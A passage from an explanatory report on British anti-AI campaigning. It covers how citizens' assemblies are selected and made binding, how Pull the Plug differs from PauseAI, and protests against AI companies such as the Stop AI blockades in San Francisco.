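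Suppose the organisers of a 100-seat AI assembly send out 30,000 letters. One in five adults is very worried about AI, and these people are keener to take part, so 10% of them reply, compared with 3.75% of everyone else.

| | Letters | Replies | Seats without a quota for worry | Seats with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very worried about AI | 6,000 | 600 | 40 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 24,000 | 900 | 60 | 80 |
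| Total | 30,000 | 1,500 | 100 | 100 |

Without a quota for how worried people are about AI, the very worried get twice as many seats as their share of the population warrants. Quotas for age, sex and region would hardly help, because worried and unworried people of the same age in the same town reply to invitations at different rates.

That could easily change a result. Suppose 80% of the very worried want to ban some use of AI, and 40% of everyone else do:

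support in the country = (0.2 × 80%) + (0.8 × 40%) = 48%

support in the assembly = (0.4 × 80%) + (0.6 × 40%) = 56%

Unless the discussions changed people's minds, the assembly would pass a ban that lacks majority support in the country, and a government that had promised to obey would have to impose it.

Organisers can correct this by asking applicants for their views and setting a quota, as in the last column. Each very worried applicant then has a 1 in 30 chance of a seat, and every other applicant about a 1 in 11 chance. Climate Assembly UK set a quota like this for concern about climate change. Organisers can't set quotas for traits the form doesn't ask about, such as trusting official letters or having free weekends, though paying members and covering their travel helps.

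Even if everyone invited agreed to come, chance could easily make a random group of 100 people differ from the country by up to ten percentage points on a closely divided question. A vote of 52 to 48 is therefore a weak guide to what the public would decide after hearing the same evidence. That is tolerable when the assembly only gives advice, but binding decisions should probably require a larger majority, such as two-thirds.

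### From evidence to a vote

At the first meetings, members hear from and question expert witnesses and people affected by the issue. They then discuss the evidence at tables of perhaps six to eight, each with a facilitator to keep the talk on the subject and stop confident members from dominating. Members draft proposals, check them for problems, revise them and then vote, usually by secret ballot.

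DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a manual for organisers, builds on principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD recommends that an assembly meet for at least four full days. It also recommends that the authority commissioning the assembly publicly commit to answering or acting on the recommendations, which does not require it to adopt them.

### What "binding" can mean in Britain

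Under parliamentary sovereignty, Parliament can make or repeal any law, and no Parliament can bind a later one. An assembly's decisions could bind ministers, but only for as long as Parliament allowed it.

The prime minister could promise to carry out whatever the assembly decided. Ministers could keep that promise on their own where they already have the power, for example over which AI systems government departments buy. Anything that needed a new law would also need MPs' votes. The courts would be very unlikely to enforce the promise if ministers broke it. In 2008 a claimant argued that the government had promised a referendum on the EU's Lisbon Treaty, but the High Court refused to make it hold one.

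A referendum on the assembly's proposals would carry more weight, but it wouldn't automatically be binding either. The 2016 vote on leaving the EU was advisory in law. But before the 2011 referendum on the voting system, Parliament passed an Act that required ministers to bring in the new system if voters approved it. Voters rejected it. Parliament could do the same for an assembly's proposals. The Canadian province of British Columbia came close to this when its government agreed in advance to hold a referendum on whatever voting system a citizens' assembly recommended. Nearly 58% of voters backed the assembly's choice in 2005, but the government had required 60%, so the province kept its existing system.

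The strongest option is probably a statute requiring ministers to turn the assembly's decisions into regulations within, say, six months, unless the House of Commons voted to reject them. If a minister did nothing, campaigners could go to court. A later Parliament could still repeal the statute with an ordinary majority. MPs passed the Fixed-term Parliaments Act in 2011 to stop prime ministers from calling early elections at will. They got around it with a short Act in 2019 when they wanted an election, and repealed it in 2022.

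The Canary, a left-wing news site, reported that some campaigners would go further and replace the House of Lords with a national citizens' assembly that has legislative power. But an assembly with the same powers as the Lords couldn't overrule the Commons, because the Lords can only delay most bills for about a year.

Belgium's small German-speaking community has a more modest system. Since 2019 its parliament has had to debate the recommendations of citizens' assemblies, but it can reject them if it gives reasons. A British government could copy this fairly easily, but doing so would not meet Pull the Plug's demand.

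British law also has a limited reach. Parliament can control what companies build, sell and do in Britain, including data centres, but American companies train most of their frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) elsewhere. PauseAI wants a treaty for this reason. Others want to use citizens' assemblies internationally. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argued for an assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. A white paper in July 2026 proposed a "citizens' track" in the United Nations' talks on AI, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). Either would have only as much power over American companies as governments chose to give it.

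### What happened in Ireland, France and Britain

Campaigners for citizens' assemblies often cite Ireland and France. Ireland's assembly led to a referendum, France's was backed by a presidential promise, and Climate Assembly UK only gave advice. The costs in the table are approximate, and the Irish figure is especially rough.

| | Ireland, on abortion | France, on climate | UK, on climate |
|---|---|---|---|
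| Dates | 2016–17 | 2019–20 | 2020 |
| Members | 99 and a chair | 150 | 108 |
| Meetings | 5 weekends | 7 long weekends | 6 weekends |
| Cost | Perhaps €2 million, for all five of the assembly's topics | €5.5 million | £520,000 |
| Proposals | Change the constitution and legalise abortion | 149 | More than 50 |
| Adopted | Yes, after a referendum, in a narrower form | About 10% unchanged and 37% in a weaker form, on one count | No agreed count |

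Ireland's constitution had given a fetus the same right to life as the mother since 1983, and governments had avoided the subject for years. In 2017, 64% of the assembly's members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, though most of them wanted a time limit. A parliamentary committee studied the report and backed repeal, and 66% of voters approved it in May 2018. The two questions were different, so the percentages are close partly by luck. Still, the results are fairly good evidence that the members' views were not very far from the country's.

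The Irish assembly had no binding power, though. Only a referendum can change Ireland's constitution, so voters had to approve any amendment the assembly recommended. In March 2024 they heavily rejected two amendments on the family and care that came from a later assembly's work, although the government had changed the wording.

The French convention is closer to what Pull the Plug wants. President Emmanuel Macron promised to submit its proposals "without filter" to a referendum or parliament, or to enact them directly as regulations. He then rejected three of them, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends, and ministers and parliament weakened many others. Members wanted to end domestic flights where a train takes less than four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. The adoption figures in the table come from the environmental news site Reporterre.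 The government claimed a much higher rate, in part by counting measures it had only partially adopted. When the members met again in 2021, they gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

This result counts against the idea that a leader's promise can bind a government, but the convention still probably got several measures into law that ministers would not have proposed themselves.

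Climate Assembly UK shows how hard it is to measure an assembly's influence. Six House of Commons committees commissioned it, and ministers never promised to follow its recommendations. Among its members, 80% supported taxes that rise as people fly more often and further, but no government has introduced such a tax. About 86% supported a ban on new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by 2030 to 2035. Two months after the report came out, the government announced that sales of new petrol and diesel cars would end in 2030. But ministers had begun consulting on bringing a ban forward before the members finished meeting, so the assembly deserves little of the credit.

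### Earlier public panels on AI

Smaller panels on AI had met in Britain before 2026. In 2019 the data protection regulator and its partners ran two citizens' juries, with 36 people in total, on whether AI systems should have to explain their decisions. The jurors mostly put accuracy first in medical cases but wanted explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, ran a 50-member council on technologies such as facial recognition. The council made 30 recommendations. In 2023 the campaign group Connected by Data brought 11 members of the public to events around the government's AI Safety Summit.

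More recently, the charity Nesta and the government's AI unit asked 140 people to weigh the risks and benefits of an AI tool for public services. Nesta's *AI social readiness* explains that the two organisations summarised the answers in a label for officials and found solid but conditional support for the tool. This is a cheap way to consult people, but the participants judged an existing tool, and the label is only advisory.

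The best recent example of a full assembly on AI may be in Snohomish County, Washington State. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how the county government should use AI. They put in more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The county had good reason to ask, since some local governments in the state were already using AI without clear policies. It could also act on most of the recommendations itself, because the question was about its own offices. It is unclear how many of the 35 it has adopted.

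A British assembly on AI in general would have a much harder job. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* nevertheless recommended one to the Scottish and UK governments in 2026. The recommendation came from a one-day "stakeholder assembly", not a citizens' assembly.

### The 2026 assembly on AI

Pull The Plug didn't name the organiser of the assembly it planned to discuss after its December march, though it called the results a "democratic people's mandate". The organiser was very probably the House of the People, a project mainly run by Assemble, which also led the discussion after the February march. The project's website has a section on its second sitting, called "The AI Sitting".

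The organisers had planned the second sitting for 19 to 22 February 2026, in Liverpool according to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025). It is unclear whether it met then or later. The sign-up form invited anyone in the UK to enter a lottery. House of the People then weighted the draw by age, geography, gender, income, ethnicity and disability.

Recruiting through an online form is weaker than sending letters to random addresses, because anyone who fills in the form must first have heard about it, often from a group they already follow. The published list of weights doesn't include views on AI. If 60% of applicants had been very worried about AI in the earlier example, support for the ban would have reached 64% in the assembly, compared with 48% in the country. The real share of worried applicants is unknown and could be lower.

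Assemble and the House of the People also held open local meetings on AI. For its *Belfast Assembly on AI and Data Centres*, Assemble invited people "from all backgrounds, all views" to help write a community charter on AI, which organisers could use to press politicians. Open meetings are a reasonable way to collect ideas, but the people who attend are entirely self-selected.

The House of the People's first sitting, in London in July 2025, gives an idea of how the organisers work. *The People's Charter*, from the House of the People, reports that 85 members, drawn from more than 1,000 applicants, met for three days. Delegates presented the results of 75 local assemblies on the first day. Scientists, economists and other experts spoke on the second day, and the members challenged the proposals and voted on the third. Over 85% agreed on priorities that included taxing wealth and cutting ties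 with Israel.

Molly May-Shelton, a co-founder of Assemble, told The Canary that the sitting cost £80,000, with 80% going on hotels and transport, and that most such assemblies cost over £1 million. Climate Assembly UK cost about half of that, so her comparison somewhat overstates the saving. But Assemble's sitting was still remarkably cheap, at roughly £940 per member against Climate Assembly UK's £4,800. Hotels and transport left only £16,000 for everything else, including finding the members, preparing the evidence and running the discussions, so volunteers must have done much of the work. Pull the Plug could plausibly raise a similar sum if it carried out its threat to set up its own assembly.

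The AI sitting produced a charter on AI. The sitting's size, recommendations and voting figures are unclear, as is Pull the Plug's role in it. Pull the Plug calls it the UK's "first major" assembly on AI, which is fair if it was about as large as the 2025 sitting, because earlier British panels on AI were mostly smaller or narrower. The word "mandate" is harder to defend. Members who had entered themselves for the lottery can offer an informed opinion, but nobody outside the assembly had agreed to be bound by it.

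There is no sign that ministers replied. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, did speak about AI on 30 November 2026, when he told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents this as a principle for all nations to adopt. It doesn't settle which humans should be in control, which is the issue Pull the Plug is complaining about.

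Ministers had no duty to reply. They are supposed to answer a parliamentary committee's report within two months, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) stated in September, but no such rule covers an assembly that campaigners organise. Kettleborough's *The People's Assembly for Nature* describes an assembly of 103 people that the National Trust, WWF and RSPB set up in 2022. Even these charities, with millions of supporters, could only publish the members' plan and ask others to act on it.

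### Is AI too fast or too technical for an assembly?

Climate Assembly UK took about ten months from the first invitation letters to the final report, partly because of the pandemic. The French convention took nearly nine months, and the resulting law took another fourteen. AI companies can release several new models in that time, so detailed rules about particular models would often be out of date before an assembly voted on them.

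Ordinary lawmaking is also slow, though. The Online Safety Act became law four and a half years after the government's first detailed plans. An assembly could set principles that outlast any one AI model, such as when a person must be able to appeal to a human, and leave the details to regulators. A permanent assembly, which the House of the People wants to become, could return to the subject every year.

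Taiwan showed that the process can be much quicker for a narrow question. In March 2024 its government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, and about 450 people then discussed online scam adverts, many of which used AI-made fakes of celebrities. Less than four months later, parliament passed a law that made platforms verify their advertisers. But hardly anyone defends scam adverts. A question that set jobs against economic growth would take longer, and the losing side would fight the result harder. Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's digital minister when the texts were sent, discussed the wider use of assemblies in AI governance with Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*.

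The objection that AI is too technical for a citizens' assembly is weaker than it looks. Criminal juries decide complicated fraud cases, and most MPs who vote on AI aren't engineers either. Many important questions about AI are about values, and the 2019 jurors handled one sensibly when they asked for different things from medical and criminal justice systems. An assembly would struggle much more with a question on which experts disagree, such as how likely advanced AI is to escape human control. Its members can't work out the size of that risk over a few weekends, although they can decide how much risk they would accept.

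They would also need someone to carry out their decisions. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI, but no single body coordinates them. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. Ministers in that position might be glad to pass the problem to an assembly, or they might equally use one as an excuse to delay for another year.

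### Who would control the assembly?

Organisers have a lot of influence over a citizens' assembly because they frame the question and pick the witnesses. The House of the People described its first sitting as a demand for change "in the face of wealth inequality, genocide and climate breakdown". A facilitator there, Yaz Ashmawi, told Byline Times that assemblies offer an alternative to the "far-right path" he thought Britain was on. People who disagreed with these views might reasonably not apply, and the members would then hear fewer objections from one another. An AI assembly run by either Pull the Plug or Nvidia would have the same problem.

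Public funding, which the group asks for, would help only if ministers didn't choose the questions and witnesses. The usual safeguard is an advisory board with people from opposing sides, who must agree on the evidence before assembly members see it. Organisers can also publish everything, let members call their own witnesses and pay outsiders to evaluate the process. These measures work reasonably well when the assembly only gives advice. Binding power would give technology companies, unions and campaigners a much stronger reason to fight over witnesses and lobby members directly.

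The most serious objection to a binding assembly is its lack of accountability. Voters can remove an MP who makes a bad decision about AI, but they can't punish 100 assembly members who go home after the final weekend. Supporters reply that voters can't remove jurors or judges either. Jurors, however, decide one case under laws others made, while this assembly would in effect make law for everyone.

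One answer is to put politicians in the assembly. PoliticsHome's *Electoral reform needs citizens and MPs in the same room* (2026) recommends this for the commission on the voting system that Burnham has promised. Ireland did it in 2012, when a convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians, with an independent chair, began work on constitutional questions. The convention recommended legalising same-sex marriage, which voters approved in 2015. The politicians had heard the same evidence as everyone else and could defend the result to their colleagues.

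Another option is to give elected politicians or the public the final say, through a Commons vote or a referendum. Either would make the assembly's decisions more legitimate but less binding. Pull the Plug would probably have to choose between an assembly that MPs can overrule and one that they would never agree to create.

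## How does Pull the Plug differ from the campaigns to pause AI?

Pull the Plug wants ordinary people to decide what happens to AI, while PauseAI campaigns for a specific policy, that companies should stop developing more capable frontier AI until somebody knows how to make it safe. The groups marched together in February 2026, although they come from camps that have often accused each other of wasting the public's time.

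### The split between AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety campaigners mainly worry that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. They tend to blame a race in which companies and countries keep developing AI because each fears that a rival will get ahead if it slows down.

AI ethics campaigners mainly worry about harm that AI does now, such as job losses, surveillance, bias and unpaid use of creative work. They blame the companies that build the systems, and the governments and employers that buy them. They see the race to develop AI as a weak excuse for training a model on an illustrator's work without paying her.

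Much of the argument is about priorities. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it had a hard job separating "mundane issues" like privacy, biased algorithms and unemployment from existential risks. The case for ranking existential risks first is mostly arithmetic. A 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people means 800 million expected deaths, and even a 0.1% chance means 8 million. But nobody can measure the probability, and someone who thinks it is practically zero has no reason to accept the ranking.

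Some safety campaigners also worry that speeches about the faults of today's chatbots may reinforce a public misunderstanding of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. When people hear about it, they easily picture a slightly better chatbot.

Ethics campaigners often reply that talk of extinction is free advertising, because it makes the product sound immensely powerful. They also think that speculating about what machines might do distracts from what companies have already done. This argument became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. All four criticised the letter as hype that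 ignored the exploitation of workers and the theft of data.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, published three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about AI catastrophes made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is decent evidence that one worry doesn't crowd out the other among the public, though ministers' time and donors' money may be harder to share between the two than the public's concern.

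The accusation of hype has also weakened as AI has improved. Huck reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and warned that AI could soon wipe out humanity. His warning is hard to read as advertising for the company because he was leaving it.

### What PauseAI asked for

PauseAI began around the time of the 2023 letter. Joep Meindertsma, an engineer in Utrecht, started coordinating online with people who wanted an international pause, according to the Indian science magazine Shaastra. The group now has chapters in about 15 countries. Joseph Miller, the director of its British branch, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that he was one of only two people at the branch's first protest in 2023.

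At the February march, PauseAI demanded that the head of every AI company publicly support a "pause in principle". Each would promise to back a pause if every other developer paused at the same time and independent auditors monitored each company and country.

A made-up example shows why the conditions matter. Companies A and B score each outcome from 0 to 4, with A's score first.

| | B pauses | B carries on |
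|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A carries on | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by carrying on. B has the same incentive, so both carry on and score 1, although each would score 3 if both paused. If A promises to pause only when B does, it can't end up with 0. But A could still cheat to try for 4, so the demand includes auditors.

This makes the promise fairly easy to make, since a chief executive can keep training new models until every rival agrees, which may never happen. PauseAI sees the promise as the first step towards a treaty, and counted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as already persuaded. SW Londoner's *Pressing pause on AI* reported that he would support a pause if there was "international collaboration", which gives him a lot of discretion.

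Under the treaty PauseAI wants, an international agency would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems. Miller thinks governments could enforce the treaty because so few companies make the necessary chips. The concentration of power in companies like Nvidia, which Pull the Plug objects to, would therefore make PauseAI's treaty easier to enforce.

### Aims, methods and supporters

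| | PauseAI UK | Pull the Plug |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Future AI that matches or exceeds humans | Present harms and a few companies' control of AI |
| Main demand | A global pause, under a treaty | Binding citizens' assemblies |
| Who must act | Company heads, then governments | The British government |
| Methods | Legal marches, lobbying, open letters, conferences | Marches, local and university campaigns, direct action |
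| Supporters | People alarmed by AI's progress, many of them new to activism | Climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student groups, among others |

PauseAI has explained in some detail how it expects to win. Miller has described two possible routes. In one, PauseAI UK becomes something like a powerful industry lobby, with 10,000 dedicated volunteers, about 15 for each of the 650 constituencies, pressing MPs whenever AI comes up.

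On the other route, a serious AI accident frightens the public and a million people march in Westminster. Miller estimated that attendance at PauseAI's protests had been doubling roughly every seven months. Starting from 300 people in February 2026, that trend would take nearly seven years to produce a million:

doublings needed = log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 300) ≈ 11.7

time needed = 11.7 × 7 months ≈ 82 months

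By the campaigners' own estimates, that could easily be too late. ControlAI, another AI safety campaign, warns that superintelligent AI could arrive before 2030. Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer, told Huck that AI could cause human extinction within two years. So the second route depends on a shock. There was a small one in September 2026. According to Foot, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days of Coxon's warning and news of AI agents hacking companies.

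Pull the Plug has published much less about how it expects to win. Judging by its campaigns, it tries to recruit people through grievances they already have, such as losing commissions to an image generator or living near a planned data centre. This gives it many potential supporters who have never thought about superintelligence, but it also makes it harder for them to agree on what would count as winning, since an assembly might do nothing about a given grievance.

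Each group's tactics suit the people it needs to persuade. PauseAI UK wants meetings with politicians. In August 2025 it published a letter, signed by more than 60 politicians, accusing Google DeepMind of failing to keep its safety commitments, and it later helped to arrange a debate in Parliament. One complaint in the letter was that the government's AI Security Institute had not been able to test a new Google model before its release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model. The timing is encouraging for PauseAI, but it doesn't show that the letter caused the change.

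Disrupting a private dinner would be an odd step for a group trying to win over MPs this way. It makes more sense for Pull the Plug, which thinks ministers already listen too much to the industry. Both groups describe themselves as non-violent, but they differ over disruption.

Their language overlaps more than their main demands do. Before an earlier protest outside Google DeepMind's office, PauseAI's list of risks included fake news, social polarisation and environmental damage, according to Islington Tribune's *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*. Matilda da Rui, PauseAI's head of strategy, told Shaastra that AI was becoming "an extremely centralised form of power", language that Pull the Plug could also have used. Pull the Plug has adopted less of PauseAI's language. Its call for the December march didn't mention extinction or loss of control, and in late November it was promoting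 an article called "AI Is Not Magic".

### How they came to march together

It is unclear which group approached the other. PauseAI wanted a bigger protest than it could organise alone, and Pull the Plug was new and had never held a protest. PauseAI's invitation described the event as the first coalition march of AI activist groups.

Frieda Lurken, Pull the Plug's co-founder, told Transformer that the two sides needed to come together to have any impact. She thought there were "good points on both sides" and that campaigners could discuss both the effects of AI today and less likely but very serious future scenarios, without playing them off against each other. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI made a similar point to the crowd, saying that they disagreed about a lot but had all concluded that AI development should slow down.

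Lurken is right that the worries don't conflict. Someone can fear both losing her job this year and people losing control of AI in five years. But campaigns have to choose which worries to emphasize, because speeches are short and a minister will remember only one or two demands. "Slow down" united the crowd partly because it didn't specify what should slow down or by how much.

Miller seems to have foreseen this problem. Before the march he said that the people at Pull the Plug were sincere and good to work with, but he kept the groups' identities separate. PauseAI had its own sign-up page, placards and demand. Some AI safety supporters still worried that an alliance built on different meanings of "AI risk" could backfire, or that politicians would respond with policies that did nothing about superintelligence.

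### Complaints from both sides

One marcher who shared PauseAI's fears had mixed feelings about the march, which was their first protest. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI, the marcher described the mood as "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". The marcher expected superintelligent AI to kill everyone but was otherwise optimistic about AI, and thought most of the speeches were poor. One speaker complained about monopolies, and another about powering data centres with nuclear reactors.

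The writer liked the chant "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!" but hated one telling chief executives and "techbros" to get back in the basement. A speaker used similar language while warming up the crowd, asking whether it could trust "the tech bros" with its data, according to The Spectator's *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (2026), a mocking account of what appears to be the same march. PauseAI UK's volunteers argued about the word "techbros" for days afterwards, and those who wanted to drop it seem to have won.

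A marcher from the other camp, sayyesdono, had almost the opposite complaint. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, sayyesdono wrote that there was too much "doomer" talk, which made AI sound more impressive than it was and had little to do with how most people encountered it. Sayyesdono called this the "worst possible popular front", but also saw some promise, as the other marcher had, in a crowd of such different people.

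The two marchers heard the same speeches, so their complaints are probably better evidence of what each disliked than of which side dominated. In the church discussion afterwards, people sometimes found little to agree on. At the LessWrong writer's table, three people were mainly worried about extinction and three about other things. People at another table reported that they could all agree on one proposal, to let users hide the AI buttons in apps like WhatsApp.

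Estimates of each group's share of the marchers also differed. The LessWrong writer had little idea which group had brought more people. Another marcher, replying to the post, guessed from online sign-ups that there were three Pull the Plug supporters for every PauseAI supporter. Miller, who had estimated an equal split, called the march a great success of coalition building.

PauseAI's page had 227 sign-ups, by one count. If 300 people marched, PauseAI brought 75 of them under the three-to-one guess, or 150 under an equal split. That is a third or two-thirds of its sign-ups, and either turnout rate is plausible for a free event on a cold Saturday, so the sign-ups don't show which estimate is right. Miller was better placed to know, but he also had a reason to want the coalition to look balanced. Even if both sides turned out in equal numbers, the speeches could have been unbalanced, as the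 LessWrong writer suspected, because Pull the Plug and its allies may have chosen most of the speakers.

### Did the alliance last?

The groups don't seem to have organised another large march together in 2026. PauseAI UK held its own on 21 November, from near the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, to demand a treaty, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS. Pull the Plug followed almost the same route two weeks later. Neither that report nor Royle's account of the December march mentions the other group taking part.

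That does not show that the two groups quarrelled. Neither appears to have announced a split, and Pull the Plug invited "any and all organisations" to its march. The sign-up form had no bloc for AI safety campaigners, but they could tick "Other". Some may well have come, since Mills described placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us".

A more likely explanation is that the two groups needed each other less. After its surge in September, PauseAI could fill a march without a partner and without speeches on subjects its supporters didn't care about. Pull the Plug had found allies among climate groups, trade unionists and opponents of data centres. Two marches also meant two chances of press coverage, though one joint march would have been larger than either.

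Organisers in the United States kept a broader coalition together around one demand. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the page for a protest on 20 October 2026, listed the safety group Stop the AI Race as a partner alongside National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. The page called for a freeze on AI and for "the people", not chief executives, to decide AI's future. The partner list suggests that a pause can appeal to people outside AI safety, though it doesn't show how much each group contributed.

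### What if an assembly voted against a pause?

In February the coalition asked the government to obey citizens' assemblies on AI and to back a global pause. The government couldn't do both if an assembly voted against a pause.

Pull the Plug would have to accept the vote, and PauseAI would find that much harder. PauseAI says it wants powerful AI to be "safe and democratically controlled", but its supporters think the wrong decision could kill everyone, which nobody could reverse. A country that pauses needlessly, by contrast, can start again later, having lost time and perhaps some medical advances.

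That argument is strong if the risk is substantial, but accepting it lets the people who are most worried decide for everyone else. *Democratising Risk*, a book chapter, argues that scholars of existential risk should be open about their moral and factual assumptions and make the judgement of such risks more democratic.

An assembly might well choose a pause anyway. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI, reported by Campaign for AI Safety (2023), 60% of people in the UK supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. The poll is weak evidence of how an assembly would vote, because a campaign commissioned it, it is three years old, and respondents hadn't spent several weekends hearing about the costs of a ban.

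The two groups' demands fit together better if the pause comes first and assemblies help decide when to end it. PauseAI's proposed treaty would let a large enough group of countries veto the release of a superhuman system, and a British assembly could instruct ministers on whether to support a veto. Neither group appears to have proposed this arrangement.

Even a successful pause would leave much of what Pull the Plug complains about unresolved. Companies could keep selling their existing models, including ones trained on copyrighted work, and would still need data centres to run them. An assembly could deal with those complaints by changing British law.

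## Are protests against AI companies becoming more disruptive?

The disruption of the London dinner had precedents. Climate activists had interrupted a technology festival in the same city three years earlier, and campaigners in San Francisco began blocking the doors of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in the autumn of 2024. Lawful protests have grown a lot since then, but it is harder to say whether disruptive ones have, partly because several groups with different grievances carry them out.

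### Interrupted speeches

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, was speaking at the CogX festival on 12 September 2023 when a man began shouting that she did not care about the future. Wingate (2023) reported in *Michelle Donelan AI speech disrupted by climate protesters* that security staff dragged him out of the hall at the O2 Arena and that a woman was then heard shouting too. The protesters belonged to Fossil Free London, the climate group that later got into the Windsor dinner, and wanted the government to stop the Rosebank oil field near Shetland.

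The group also interrupted two sessions with speakers from Shell, which sponsored the festival. TechInformed reported that one interruption came as Shell's general manager for AI was about to describe how AI could help the move to cleaner energy. The festival's chief executive, Charlie Muirhead, replied that fossil fuel companies needed to be part of the conversation.

The activists who disrupted CogX, where the audience had come to hear about AI, had no complaint about AI itself. They promised to disrupt any event that took oil companies' money. CogX is therefore a precedent for the tactic of disrupting events, but it shouldn't be counted as opposition to AI.

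On 21 October 2026, Greenpeace Germany activists interrupted Jensen Huang's keynote in Berlin to protest against Nvidia itself. About 20 minutes into the speech, they stood on chairs and held up a banner telling the company to "clean up your dirty business". One asked Huang what he was doing about the Nvidia chips found in Russian drones. (Ukraine says it has also found them in a cruise missile.) Huang told security staff to give her a chance, Stanciuc reported, and then said, "All important issues, but let me get through my keynote." The staff led the protesters out and he resumed his presentation.

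It was a good-humoured reply that committed him to nothing. Nvidia's own live blog of the speech left the interruption out.

Greenpeace International published its demands the next day. It repeated Greenpeace's earlier call for investment in renewable energy and asked Nvidia to extend its target of 100% renewable power from its own operations to its whole manufacturing supply chain by 2030. It also wants independent audits of everyone who sells Nvidia's products, to prevent their use in military equipment or human rights abuses. Most of the press release was about energy and the environment, and weapons came up only in the final demand. But neither Greenpeace organisation had put out a statement by the afternoon of the protest, so early reports had to rely on what people had heard in the room, and the question about drones made the headline.

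### Blockades in San Francisco

Stop AI, a small group that wants a permanent end to the development of AI that matches or exceeds humans, carried out most of the blockades. Its founders, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, came from PauseAI, which rejects law-breaking. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, told Fortune (2026) that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to use civil disobedience, which means openly breaking a law in protest.

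Stop AI took its inspiration from Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, a hostile article. Pull the Plug also grew out of one of those groups, though there is no sign that it works with Stop AI. Stop AI members blocked OpenAI's doors several times between October 2024 and February 2025.

The best-documented blockade took place on 22 February 2025. According to *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS*, a press release from the San Francisco District Attorney, the protesters chained the front door, locked the chain with a large padlock and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so the officers cited them and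 cut the chain.

One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, who became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. She planned to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. In California, a defendant must reasonably have believed that the harm was imminent and that there was no adequate legal way to prevent it. Both conditions are difficult for someone protesting against AI to meet. The catastrophe they fear may be years away, and the police had just offered Kaufmyn a legal place to protest.

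Her lawyer also subpoenaed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apparently to question him about his past warnings. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that the court quashed the subpoena. It is unclear whether the judge let the jury consider a necessity defense. The jury convicted her on four counts, including trespass and unlawful assembly.

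Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail and guessed that she would get about 30 days. She got 14 days minus time served, or about a week, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). Democracy Now! more cautiously said she was "believed to be" the first person jailed for protesting against the development of AI. She was the first only if "jailed" means serving a sentence, because Reichstadter had already spent time in the county jail in December 2025, after police accused him of breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

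Stop AI returned to the tactic on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public. More than 100 people demonstrated outside the company's headquarters, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026). By half past two, most of them had left, and police had handcuffed at least four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors. Officers then lined up across the entrance while the remaining protesters walked around the building with signs.

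Many of the demonstrators had come for Ban RSI, a rally with a different purpose. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which builds another. The arrests Pho saw involved only about one in 25 of the demonstrators, so it would be wrong to describe the whole crowd as a blockade.

These blockades are disruptive because they stopped people from using a door, but they probably do very little to slow AI development. Many of a software company's staff can work from home for a day, and the computers that train its models are in data centres elsewhere.

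### Hunger strikes

A hunger strike is much harder on the protester than a blockade, but it interferes less with the company because employees can walk past. It isn't direct action as campaigners use the term, because it works only if the company or the public cares what happens to the striker.

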